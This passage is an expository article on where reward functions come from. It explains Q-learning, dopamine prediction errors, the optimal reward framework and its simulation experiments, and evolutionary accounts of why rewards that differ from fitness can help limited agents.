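# Where Rewards Come From: Evolutionary and Cognitive Accounts of Reward, and What They Imply for Designing AI Rewards

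## What is a reward, and why does its origin need explaining?

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, which may be an animal, a robot or a program, can improve its behaviour by trial and error when its only guidance is a number, called the reward, that scores how well things are going. The idea comes from animal psychology, particularly Edward Thorndike's 1911 "Law of Effect", which holds that animals tend to repeat actions that have led to satisfying results. Computer scientists later expressed the idea mathematically, and neuroscientists then used the mathematics to model how animals' brains learn from food and drink.

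Learning theory takes the reward as given. In a chess program, a programmer chooses the reward, such as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Nobody chooses an animal's rewards in this way, so their origin needs explaining. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) proposes that evolution sets them by selecting for rewards that lead to reproductive success, given how the animal learns and the range of environments it may be born into.

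### Learning from a number

In a simple example, a rat moves among three rooms in a row: a nest on the left, a passage in the middle, and a larder with a piece of cheese on the right. The *state* is the room the rat is in. At each time step the rat takes an *action*, left or right. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, such as "always go right". The *reward function* assigns a number to each state or event. Here it assigns 1 to reaching the cheese, which ends the trial, and 0 to everything else.

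The rat's task is to collect as much reward as it can over the whole future, with later rewards usually counting for less. This total is called the *return*, and it equals r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, each step of delay shrinks a reward by a tenth. A rat that always goes right then gets a return of 1 from the passage and 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from the nest. The *value function* is the agent's estimate of these returns, so the passage has a high value even though arriving there gives no reward.

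A newborn rat knows none of these values and has to learn them. Q-learning, the algorithm that Singh and colleagues gave their simulated agents, uses a table of estimates Q(s, a), each of them a guess at the return from taking action a in state s. After every step the algorithm adjusts one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has just reached, and "max" is the highest estimate among the actions b available in that state. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

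Suppose that α is 0.5 and that after a few trials the rat's estimate for going right is 0.2 in the nest and 0.8 in the passage, where going right is its best option. It now steps from the nest into the passage and gets no reward. The new estimate for going right from the nest is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.10 + 0.36 = 0.46.

The estimate more than doubled on a step that gave no reward, because the rat reached a place with better prospects than its old estimate implied. The old estimate was 0.2 and the new evidence suggested 0.72. The difference, 0.52, is the *prediction error*, and the update moved the estimate by half that amount. Over many trials, the value of the cheese spreads backwards through the rooms until the two estimates settle at 1 and 0.9. For this to happen, the rat must sometimes try actions that look unpromising, so the simulated agents took a random action with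 a small probability at each step and otherwise took the action with the highest estimate.

### The cheese, the signal, the prediction and the score

Everyday speech uses "reward" for several things in this story, including the cheese. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) uses the word for such objects, which induce learning, approach, choices and emotions. The number 1 is a *reward signal*, the term *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) recommends because a learning algorithm receives a number, not an object. The same object can produce different signals, as water does in a thirsty rat and a sated one. A signal can also occur without a rewarding object, as when animals with no unmet needs work hard for electrical stimulation of certain parts of the brain.

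The learned prediction, 0.46 in the example, changes with experience, while the reward function stays fixed. If someone moves the cheese to the nest, the rat has to revise every estimate in its table, but reaching the cheese still gives a reward of 1.

Fitness scores the rat's whole life by the standard of natural selection. Singh and colleagues represent *fitness* as a function that takes an agent's complete history in its environment and returns a single number. For an artificial agent, the designer's objective plays the same role. A company might judge a delivery robot by how many parcels it delivered in a year, regardless of the signal the robot learned from. A rat doesn't learn from its fitness, because much of the score is determined only after the rat dies. It learns from the reward signal, and the reward function determines whether accumulating that signal also produces high fitness.

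### What dopamine does and does not explain

Neuroscientists studying the chemical messenger dopamine found something closer to the 0.52 in the example than to the 1, so their finding does not explain the origin of reward.

The classic evidence comes from recordings of single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) interpreted these recordings with the mathematics of reinforcement learning in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*. In one task, a small light came on, the monkey touched a lever, and it received a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the burst followed the light instead, and the juice produced no burst because the monkey could now predict it. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped below its resting rate just when the juice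 was due, more than a second after the light. Between 55 and 80 percent of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways.

All of this follows from one formula for the prediction error,

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t),

where V is the predicted return. Unexpected juice makes r positive with no prediction to set against it, so δ is positive. Fully expected juice cancels against the prediction and δ is zero. If the juice fails to arrive, r is zero, the prediction remains to be subtracted, and δ is negative. The rat's error of 0.52 has the same form, 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2, with Q-learning's estimates in the place of V.

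Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, count the match between dopamine activity and prediction errors among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. There is also causal evidence. An animal that already knows a light predicts food will normally learn nothing about a sound added to the light, because the food is no surprise. When experimenters artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons, the rats did learn about the added cue. But Dudhabhate and Costa also describe many dopamine neurons whose activity does not look like a prediction error. In one region, dopamine climbs steadily as an animal nears a reward it fully expects, which the original model rules out but a modified one can accommodate. The single number r is also a simplification for real animals, because they do not seem to have one dopamine signal for all rewards. The modelling paper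 *Reward Bases* presents preliminary evidence that some dopamine neurons track errors about one type of reward more than another, and it cites an experiment in which food and water, infused directly into the stomach, raised the activity of separate groups of neurons.

The findings for and against the theory don't show where r comes from, because the formula takes r as an input for computing the error. Schultz and colleagues list "access to a measure of reward value" first among the things a brain would need to compute δ. Apple and juice set off the burst, while a puff of air to the hand or a drop of saline in the mouth does not. The theory takes that difference as given and explains what the animal learns from it.

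### Primary and secondary reward

Psychologists call the juice in that experiment a *primary reward* because its power to reinforce behaviour is built in. The light is a *secondary reward*, which acquired this power during the monkey's life by reliably coming before the juice. An earlier cue can become rewarding in the same way, by predicting a secondary reward. A secondary reward loses its power if the primary reward no longer follows it.

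Reinforcement learning makes the same division. The reward function supplies primary reward, and the value function generates secondary reward, because a rise in predicted return strengthens an action much as reward would. This is why a step into an empty passage could reinforce going right. Barto gives the example of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that could in effect reward itself at once for an early move whose benefit came only much later in the game.

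Learning theory therefore explains secondary rewards by what they predict, which is primary rewards. But this chain of prediction must end in a reward that the animal's learning during its lifetime can't explain. Barto suggests that a similar relation holds across evolution. The light became rewarding because it predicted juice within one monkey's life. Sweet juice may itself be rewarding because, over a great many lives, sweetness predicted survival and offspring.

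If that is right, evolution can only build primary rewards around regularities that outlast individuals. If food has always grown in places with a certain look, an animal might be born attracted to that look. It would not be born attracted to one particular spot unless that spot had provided food for many generations. The animal would have to learn where to find food this year.

### Where the reward signal is made

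Textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning obscure this. They show an agent sending actions to an environment and receiving states and rewards in return. The rewards come from a part of the environment called the *critic*. If the agent is taken to be an animal, the diagram suggests that rewards come from the outside world.

Singh and colleagues call that reading "seriously misleading" and use a redrawn diagram that goes back to a 2004 paper by Barto, Singh and Chentanez. The diagram divides the environment into an outer environment, which is the world beyond the animal's skin, and an inner environment, which is everything inside the animal except the component that learns from reward. Only that component is now called the "agent". The organism is the agent plus the inner environment.

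The outer environment produces sensations. The inner environment turns these into the states that the agent learns about, and the critic, which is part of the inner environment, turns them into reward signals. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues prefer to call the agent's outputs decisions rather than actions, because muscles, which also belong to the inner environment, are needed to turn a decision into an action. Some decisions act only inside the body, such as the release of a hormone, which Barto mentions.

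On this picture, the rat's nervous system generates a reward signal when the rat eats the cheese, and a differently built nervous system might generate none. The trigger can be outside the animal (a pat on the head), inside it (recalling a pleasant memory), or a combination of the two (water during thirst). Every reward signal arises inside the animal, so the signal's location can't distinguish *extrinsic* reward, for an outcome such as food, from *intrinsic* reward, for an activity such as play. The trigger's location can't distinguish them either, since a monkey that fiddles with a mechanical puzzle for its own sake is responding to an object in front of it, while the appeal of food depends on hunger, which is internal.

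The redrawing doesn't change the equations. It is also a simplification, as Barto acknowledges, since an organism might contain many such learning agents, each with its own reward signal. It is useful because it treats the critic as part of the organism's anatomy, which has a history, so we can ask why the critic took this form rather than another.

### The question

Learning theory cannot answer that because, according to Singh and colleagues, the theory and its algorithms are "completely insensitive" to the source of rewards, so long as the rewards are bounded in size. The bound keeps returns finite. For example, if no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.9, no return can exceed 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

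Suppose the rat's reward function assigned 1 to every time step spent in the nest and 0 to cheese. Q-learning would still work. The estimated value of staying in the nest would climb towards 10, and the rat would learn never to leave and would starve. By the theory's standards nothing would have gone wrong, because the rat would have found the best policy for the reward function it was born with. To call that reward function bad, we need a standard from outside the theory, and for an animal the natural candidate is fitness.

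Barto considers the theory's generality an advantage, and for engineering it surely is, because the same algorithms work whether the reward stands for a full stomach, an addictive drug or a won game. For understanding animals it is a drawback, because a theory that fits every possible reward function gives no reason to expect the ones that animals have.

Evolution did not make fitness itself the reward for people, though that might seem the obvious design. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Barto quotes, start from the premise that successful descendants are what counts in evolution and ask "why do people have utility for anything else?" More precisely, given an agent that learns in a certain way and a range of environments it may find itself in, why does it have this reward function rather than another, such as one that rewards only what counts toward fitness?

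Singh, Lewis and Barto explain the origin of rewards by selection. The same learner behaves differently under different reward functions, and the reward functions that lead to higher-scoring lives persist. An older tradition, which the psychologist Clark Hull made influential in the 1940s, starts from bodily need and treats reward as the reduction of a deficit such as hunger or thirst. Bodily need doesn't explain exploration and play well, so other psychologists have argued that animals find novelty, or growing competence, rewarding in itself. People also spend years on a stamp collection or a mathematical proof, which no ancestor can have been selected for pursuing, and some researchers therefore hold that a goal, once adopted, becomes a source of reward in its own right. Many of these goals come from other people, through imitation, teaching and praise, so social learning is another possible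 origin of what a person finds rewarding.

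## What makes one reward function better than another?

According to Singh and colleagues, one reward function is better than another if it gives the same learner higher average fitness across the worlds the learner might be born into. Anyone can make this comparison in simulation with a learner, a set of worlds and a way to score the learner's fitness over each lifetime.

Suppose that half of all rats are born in houses with cheese in the right-hand room, and the other half in houses with cheese in the left-hand room. One reward function assigns 1 to reaching the cheese, and another assigns 1 to reaching the right-hand room. When the cheese is on the right, both lead the rat to it, and the rat eats perhaps 80 pieces in its life. When the cheese is on the left, a rat rewarded for reaching the cheese still eats 80 pieces, but one rewarded for reaching the right-hand room eats almost none.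 The cheese reward is better because rats with it eat 80 pieces on average, compared with about 40 for rats with the other reward. The two rewards would be equally good if every house had its cheese on the right.

### The definition

The formal version defines the best reward function, r*, for a given agent:

r* = arg max E[F(h)], taken over all r in R.

"Arg max" picks out the r that makes the quantity after it as large as possible, and E stands for the expected value, or average. The other ingredients are these:

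- The *agent* is the learner with everything about it fixed except the reward function, including its algorithm, its senses and its memory.
- R is the set of reward functions this agent could have. Its internal machinery must be able to represent them, so an animal that can't sense magnetic fields can't have a reward that depends on them.
- The *distribution of environments* states which worlds the agent might be born into and how likely each one is.
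- The *history* h is the complete record of what the agent observed and did during one life. Chance affects both the choice of world and the events within it, so E averages over both.
- The *fitness function* F scores the history. It can take any form, such as the number of offspring or, in the experiments below, the number of meals.

The discount factor γ is part of the agent and does not affect F. An agent may give less weight to later rewards, but a meal at the end of its life adds as much to its fitness as a meal at the start.

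One reward function in R translates fitness directly into reward. If fitness counts children, this *fitness-based reward* might be 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. Singh and colleagues require R to include it, so the optimal reward function can never do worse than the fitness-based one. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) adapts the framework for designers of artificial agents by replacing fitness with the designer's objective, and the same guarantee holds.

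The guarantee follows from the definition, so it is not evidence about animals or machines. Experiments are needed to show whether any reward function beats the fitness-based one, by how much, and what the best one looks like. Singh and colleagues also say that their argument doesn't need strictly optimal reward functions, only ones that give some advantage over others, and that their searches aimed for good ones.

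### A search inside a search

To score each candidate reward function, the experimenters' program drew a world at random, gave the agent a fresh table of estimates, ran it for a full lifetime under that reward function, and recorded its fitness. The program repeated this for many worlds and averaged the results.

This procedure contains two searches. The outer search evaluates candidate reward functions by fitness. In the inner search, which takes place within each life, the agent uses Q-learning to look for good behaviour based only on the reward signal. The outer search can influence behaviour only by changing the reward function.

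Singh and colleagues hypothesize that the reward function should capture what stays the same across environments, along with fixed facts about the agent, while the value function should capture what is particular to the agent's current environment. For example, a liking for cheese can be built in, but each rat has to learn where to find cheese.

### The Hungry-Thirsty experiment

The first test took place in a simulated six-by-six grid. Walls with gaps in them divided the grid into four rooms. One corner held unlimited food and another held unlimited water. Their positions varied from life to life, with twelve possible arrangements, but stayed fixed within a life. The agent could eat, drink, or move in four directions, though moves sometimes failed.

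Eating made the agent not-hungry for one time step, and each not-hungry step added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 at every step, so the agent could not stay at the food and eat forever.

The agent could sense its position, its hunger and its thirst. The reward function could depend only on hunger and thirst, so a candidate consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination. The experimenters tried 3,240 candidates, with lives of 75,000 steps. The winner had these values:

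| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The large rewards for not being hungry are unsurprising, since that is exactly what fitness measures. In the top row, a hungry agent loses 0.05 per step when thirsty and only 0.01 when not, so the reward function includes a thirst penalty of 0.04, even though thirst is not part of the fitness measure.

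For comparison, Singh and colleagues looked at two kinds of fitness-based reward. A *simple* one gives a positive reward for being not-hungry and 0 otherwise. A more general one can assign any two values, one to being not-hungry and one to everything else, so it can give a small negative reward for each step without food. The best simple reward did very badly. The best general one did better, but many candidates outperformed it, and all of them penalized thirst. Fitness peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04, and only rewards with penalties in a narrow band around that value beat the best reward that ignored thirst.

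The bottom row of the table probably means little. An agent is both not hungry and thirsty only if thirst returns just as it eats, which happens at about one meal in ten, so the search had few cases for distinguishing 1.0 from 0.5.

### Why a thirst penalty leads to more eating

The agent can't eat without drinking, so if it learned perfectly from a reward for eating alone, it would visit the water as often as necessary, even without a penalty for thirst. But it takes a long time to learn this.

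A thirsty agent that is rewarded only for eating gets no reward until it reaches the water, drinks, walks to the food before thirst returns, and eats. Q-learning passes value back one step at a time, and its table has separate entries for being thirsty and not thirsty in each square. Drinking gets a high estimate only after value has spread from the food, through the not-thirsty entries, back to the water. Until then, the agent rates drinking no higher than bumping into a wall. Thirst slows the process further, because the chance of walking ten steps without becoming thirsty again is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

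Now add the penalty. After a drink, the agent loses 0.01 per step instead of 0.05 until thirst returns. Allowing for the discount factor of 0.99, the improvement is worth about

0.04 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 0.37

compared with staying thirsty. The agent can discover this at the water alone, before it has ever eaten, and the value of drinking then spreads out into routes to the water. An agent that drinks regularly is more often able to eat when it happens upon the food. It gets its first meals sooner, and it has more chances to learn the way from water to food.

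A larger penalty for thirst is not better, because the agent can also avoid thirst by standing at the water and drinking. With the winning values, a meal is worth at least 0.51 more than a hungry, not-thirsty step, which makes up for about twelve thirsty steps. If the penalty were 0.4, a meal would make up for little more than one thirsty step, and a trip to the food would seldom be worthwhile. Singh and colleagues saw this happen with some reward functions, which kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time than the winner did but led it to eat too rarely to score well.

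Within each life, the winning reward function led the agent to shuttle between the food and the water. The reward function contained no information about their locations, which the agent learned from experience and stored in its value function, as the hypothesis predicted.

### The Boxes experiment

The Boxes experiment used the same grid but replaced the food and water with two boxes, in any two of the four corners. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the box stayed half-open for one step, during which the agent could eat. The box then opened fully and the food escaped. A fully open box had a 0.1 probability of closing at each step. Each meal added 1 to fitness and left the agent satiated for one step.

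The reward function assigned a number to each of the seven possible combinations of hunger and the state of both boxes, and the experimenters tried 54,000 such assignments. The experiment had two conditions. In the constant condition, lives lasted 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the step condition, lives lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so no behaviour could earn fitness during that time.

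These were the best reward functions overall and the best fitness-based ones:

| Agent and boxes | Constant: best | Constant: fitness-based | Step: best | Step: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
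| Hungry, one open and one half-open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one closed and one half-open | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

A box is half-open only just after the agent has opened it, so those two rows show how much each reward function rewards opening boxes. In the constant condition, the best reward function gives 0.1 or 0.2. In the step condition it gives −0.01, which is still 0.04 more than it gives for any other hungry step. The fitness-based reward functions give no extra reward for opening boxes.

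The effect is clearest in the step condition. Under the fitness-based reward, the agent receives −0.01 at every step for the first 10,000 steps, whatever it does. All its estimates approach the same value, −0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = −1, so it learns nothing that distinguishes a box from bare floor. Under the best reward function, opening an empty box briefly raises the reward, so the agent learns where the boxes are, how to reach them and how to open them, which an observer would call play. When food appears at step 10,000, this agent only has to learn to eat it. Its fitness rises at a nearly constant rate from then on, whereas the fitness of the agent with the fitness-based reward rises slowly at first and faster as it learns.

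The search compared 54,000 reward functions, each a set of seven numbers, by how many meals the agents ate. Although the search wasn't set up to favour play, the reward functions that made half-open boxes relatively rewarding led to more meals. As with thirst, the balance between rewards mattered. Some reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

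The winning agents also ran back and forth between the two boxes, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited near one box for it to close. Singh and colleagues had chosen the closing probability to make running the better strategy. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, which is longer than the average walk between boxes. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, argue instead that waiting is optimal, because they calculate a 0.684 chance that the current box closes before the agent could reach the other. Their distances of 5, 7, 10 and 15 steps give 0.573. Both figures are above one half, but they measure how often the nearby box closes first, not how many meals each strategy yields. Waiting must be better when the boxes are 15 steps apart, and running is probably better when they are 5 apart. Running between boxes is therefore weaker evidence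 for the value of the searched reward than the head start in the step condition.

### How much of the gain comes from optimism?

In both experiments, the agent's estimates began as random numbers between −0.001 and 0.001, so how it explored depended heavily on whether the reward for an ordinary step was zero or slightly negative. This effect is unrelated to thirst or boxes.

Suppose that the agent stands next to a wall, and that its highest estimate, 0.0008, happens to be for walking into the wall. Let the learning rate be 0.1. With a reward of 0, the update barely changes the estimate, which shrinks by a tenth of a percent each time. It would take almost 700 attempts to halve it. Apart from its occasional random moves, the agent may go on walking into the wall for a very long time. With a reward of −0.05, one attempt gives

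0.9 × 0.0008 + 0.1 × (−0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0008) ≈ −0.004.

Any untried action must have a higher estimate than this, so the agent tries something else next. Researchers call such starting estimates *optimistic* because they are higher than the rewards the agent then receives, and they lead the agent to try every action.

Singh and colleagues suggest that simple fitness-based rewards did so badly because they can't be negative. Consistent with this, Sowerby and Zhou (2022) later found in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* that Q-learning agents learn faster from a penalty on each step than from a reward at the goal. The gap between the best reward function and the best simple fitness-based one therefore exaggerates the benefit of rewarding water or play. The fairer comparison is with the best general fitness-based reward, which can also be negative, and the searched reward functions beat that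 one too.

Reward functions found by search may not beat simple hand-written ones by much. Dabney and Barto reran both worlds with a different learning algorithm. In Hungry-Thirsty, a hand-written reward of 1.0 for becoming not-hungry and −0.1 for everything else was among the best performers, alongside the reward function from the 2009 search. In Boxes, with food available throughout, the agent earned a total of 11,847 with a simple hand-written reward based on fitness, 89 percent of the 13,374 it earned with the searched one. The searched reward functions were at some disadvantage in these comparisons because the original search had selected them for a different learner.

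Sorg isolated the optimism effect more cleanly, in a world called Fish-or-Bait. The agent could eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry a worm to another corner and exchange it for a fish, worth 1.0. Fishing earned more reward but took much longer to learn. Sorg compared the best reward function found by search with the designer's values plus a constant, choosing the best constant for each length of life. Adding a constant can make the agent as optimistic or pessimistic as desired without changing its preference for fish over worms.

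The searched reward function still performed better at every length of life from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, slightly in short lives and by a wide margin in long ones. In lives of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent had time to learn to fish but not enough to benefit from it. The best reward function for these lives gave a high reward for worms and a large penalty for fish. This reverses the designer's preferences, which adding a constant to the designer's reward could not do. In lives of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward function favoured fish and penalised eating worms. Optimism therefore accounts for only part of the advantage of searched rewards.

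### Fitting the reward to the learner

The definition holds the agent fixed and varies only the reward function, but the experiments also varied the agent's learning settings. For each candidate reward function, the experimenters tried several combinations of learning rate and exploration rate and kept the highest average fitness. The comparison was fair because the fitness-based rewards also got their best settings. But each score depends on both the reward function and the settings chosen for it, so the same reward function might do worse in a learner with different settings.

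Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested how much the ranking of reward functions depends on the agent's learning settings. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions in a modified Hungry-Thirsty world with 200-step episodes, and ranked the functions by how much the agents ate. They then changed one setting and ranked the functions again. The two rankings were almost unrelated. The correlation between them was 0.07 when the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when the learning rate changed from 0.25 to 0.05, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

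The best reward functions changed as well. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same as in the original experiment, the best one gave −0.05 for every hungry step and 0.5 for every not-hungry one, whether or not the agent was thirsty. This is a fitness-based reward with a small deduction at each step. The result shows how easily the benefit of a thirst penalty can disappear, but it doesn't refute the original finding, because Booth and colleagues used a coarser set of values that did not allow a penalty of exactly 0.04, and they trained for 400,000 steps instead of 75,000. They also tested 107 reward functions with algorithms that train neural networks. For two of these algorithms, PPO and A2C, the best was the plain fitness reward of 1 for not-hungry and 0 for hungry, the kind that did badly in 2009.

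These results fit the theory in one respect, since the best reward function, by definition, depends on the agent. They are evidence against the idea that any learner in a world with food and water would benefit from a reward for drinking, which the Hungry-Thirsty experiment might seem to suggest.

The experimenters' choices also shaped what the search could find. They let the reward function depend on thirst in one world and on the state of the boxes in the other, and these features turned out to be useful. The search could not have found a reward for opening boxes if the reward function's inputs had not shown whether a box was half-open. For Boxes, the experimenters also chose the numerical values to search over after some experience with that world.

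*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) partly answers this objection. It replaced the list of candidates with genetic programming, which breeds and mutates small programs, and let the reward function use any numbers. In Hungry-Thirsty, this search found a reward function that performed better than the 2009 winner. Adding the agent's position as an input improved the result slightly. Adding up to four meaningless random inputs slowed the search relatively little, which suggests that the search learned to ignore them, though someone still had to choose which inputs to include. A fuller study, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), found that the benefit was slight when the Hungry-Thirsty world stayed the same throughout the agent's life, and larger when the world changed or the agent's life was short.

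The top scorer among thousands of candidates may also have been partly lucky. The differences between types of reward function in the 2009 paper are too statistically significant to be luck, but luck could still affect which candidate came first and its exact values. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested this in a later search with a neural-network learner. On fresh runs, the three finalists from one search method all did worse than before, and the top one's average success rate during training fell from 0.707 to 0.587. Three finalists from a purely random search did slightly better than before, so the problem doesn't always arise.

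Finally, the worlds were tiny, with only 36 squares, and each reward function was made of four or seven numbers, so the experimenters could try nearly every combination on their list. Even so, testing 54,000 candidates in 200 lives of 10,000 steps each takes about 108 billion simulated steps. An animal's rewards could depend on far more features, and nobody could list all the combinations.

### What the experiments say about evolution

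In the 2009 experiments, a program tried each candidate reward function on a list. There was no population or inheritance, so nothing evolved. Singh and colleagues deliberately left open what process does the search. Niekum's result shows that variation and selection can also find such reward functions, at least in a small world with a fixed way of counting fitness.

The experiments are best read as showing that selection for eating alone can produce a built-in liking for other things, such as water or opening boxes. Such likings therefore do not necessarily need a separate explanation. They evolved in these worlds because the agents had to learn and had limited time to do so.

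The rewards animals actually have may not be optimal. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that people often mistake evolution for the optimization of fitness. They cite Herbert Simon's observation that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice", or settle for what is good enough. They also point to genetic drift, in which traits spread by chance, and to relaxed selection, in which the pressure maintaining a trait weakens. An animal's reward for some activity might therefore be a leftover or an accident. This is compatible with the more modest claim that reward functions tend to spread when they bring an advantage, but it means we can't infer that a reward was best for an animal's ancestors just because the animal has it.

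Hamidi and Deacon also stress that organisms change the environments they live in, and that the two then evolve together. The formula for r* cannot represent this, because its distribution of environments is fixed. In the simulations, no agent's behaviour affected the next agent's environment, and agents did not compete for food.

The hardest part of applying the theory to a real animal is specifying the terms of the formula. In the simulations, the experimenters knew how the agent learned, which reward functions it could have, which worlds it might meet and what counted as fitness, because they had chosen them all. For a rat or a person, each of these is uncertain, and Booth and colleagues found that changing the discount factor alone can reorder the candidate reward functions almost completely. To explain why rats enjoy exploring, for example, a biologist would need evidence, independent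 of that enjoyment, about how rats learn and where their ancestors lived. Without such evidence, the biologist could make almost any reward function come out best by choosing a suitable learner and set of worlds.

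## Why can a reward that differs from fitness produce more fitness?

A reward that differs from fitness can produce more fitness only when the agent is limited in some way. In the 2009 simulations, the agents had too little time to learn everything from meals alone, so a penalty for thirst or a reward for opening boxes raised their fitness. Agents with other limitations, such as wrong beliefs or trouble detecting small differences, need different rewards.

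### An agent without limits

If an agent draws the right conclusions from everything it observes, can instantly work out the consequences of every possible plan, and has fitness as its reward, it chooses the plan with the highest expected fitness. Because plans are judged by expected fitness, another reward function can at best lead to an equally good plan. One that also rewarded eating might sometimes lead the agent to eat when reproducing would have added more to its fitness.

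Even with unlimited time to learn, a reward for eating might not produce the most fitness. A Q-learning agent that lived forever in an unchanging world would eventually find the best policy from this reward. But Singh and colleagues point out that fitness depends on the agent's whole life, including the meals it missed while it was learning.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) make a more general version of this argument in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They define an agent as any rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. Limited computing power restricts a designer to a subset of all possible agents, called *bounded agents*. If the designer's objective is also the reward, the best bounded agent usually does worse than the best possible agent. A well-chosen different reward can close part of this gap. As the subset grows towards the full set, the gap shrinks, and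 so does the benefit of a different reward.

### Limited information

Animals have no built-in knowledge of nutrition or of the odds of famine. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) shows how a taste for an act such as eating can make up for this ignorance.

Their agent makes a single decision. It comes across an option, such as some food, and can accept or reject it. If it accepts, it survives to reproduce with probability p, and if it rejects, with probability q. It doesn't know p or q. It receives a signal about each, which may be unreliable, and it has one fixed rule for turning signals into estimates. Survival is worth 1 to the agent and failure is worth 0. Evolution may also have attached a bonus, b, to the act of accepting, whatever happens afterwards. The agent accepts if

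b + (estimate of p) > (estimate of q).

For the sake of fitness, it ought to accept whenever p is greater than q. The best bonus therefore satisfies

E[p − q, given that the agent is undecided] = 0,

where the agent is undecided when the two sides of the inequality are equal. If accepting were the better choice on average in those cases, a slightly larger bonus would tip them the right way and raise fitness. If rejecting were better, a smaller bonus would help. A bonus of zero is best only if p and q really are equal, on average, when the agent's estimates of them are equal. An agent that interprets its signals correctly meets this condition, so it needs no reward except for survival itself.

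In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent observes it exactly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about q is pure noise, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without a bonus, the agent is undecided when the signal equals p. In those cases p averages 1/2, so accepting is better by 1/6 on average. With a bonus of 1/3, the agent is undecided when the signal equals p + 1/3. This can happen only when p is below 2/3, so p then averages 1/3, the same as q. The bonus raises the agent's chance of success from 50 percent to about 52.5 percent. An agent that knew q would succeed 55.6 percent of the time without a bonus.

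The bonus corrects a misjudgement rather than measuring how valuable the act is. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't also need to like courtship for its own sake, however important courtship is. Only the error in close decisions matters, because a small change in the bonus affects only those decisions.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution adjusted the agent's tastes instead of improving its beliefs because tastes are much easier to adjust. If animals differ slightly in how much they like carrots, selection can favour whichever degree of liking works best, however complicated the chemistry behind it. Evolving a brain with innate knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would take a far larger search, and an animal cannot learn the link between particular nutrients and healthy births within its own lifetime. Samuelson and Swinkels also cite the economist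 Arthur Robson, who argues that an animal has too few offspring to learn much from a reward for offspring alone, but eats often enough to learn from a reward for eating. His argument is closer to the one about learning in the 2009 simulations.

The theory can explain some preferences that look irrational. Many people fear snakes even after hearing that a particular snake is harmless, but few fear mushrooms, which can also kill. Suppose crossing a snake-infested swamp is fatal one time in 1,000 and otherwise has no noticeable effect. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe and crosses it daily has about a 31 percent chance of dying within a year. Now suppose a poisonous mushroom kills two in every 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill. Eating it once is twice as dangerous as crossing the swamp once, but nearly everyone who eats it survives and stops eating it. A fear that persists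 despite reassurance is therefore more useful for dangers that give no warning.

Temptation has a similar explanation. Cashews on the table are hard to resist, and many people would rather have them out of sight than sit beside them without eating any. A hunter may have good information about whether today's hunt is dangerous but poor information about whether it is safe to skip a meal, because famine can follow many good years. A high reward for meat would send the hunter out on dangerous days, while a low one would lead the hunter to pass up food within reach. A moderate reward for eating, combined with a penalty for leaving visible food uneaten, avoids both mistakes. In one numerical example, the best bonus for eating is 1/8 and the best penalty for passing up visible food is 1/4, so the total incentive to eat is 3/8 when the food is in view and 1/8 when it isn't.

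These explanations describe what could have happened, and their probabilities are invented. Samuelson and Swinkels also found that the best bonus depends on fine details of the agent's information. The bonus should usually be smaller when the information is better, but in one of their examples the best bonus is zero where the agent's information is worse and negative where it is better. We therefore can't tell from a strong liking alone which misjudgement it corrects.

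### Limited planning

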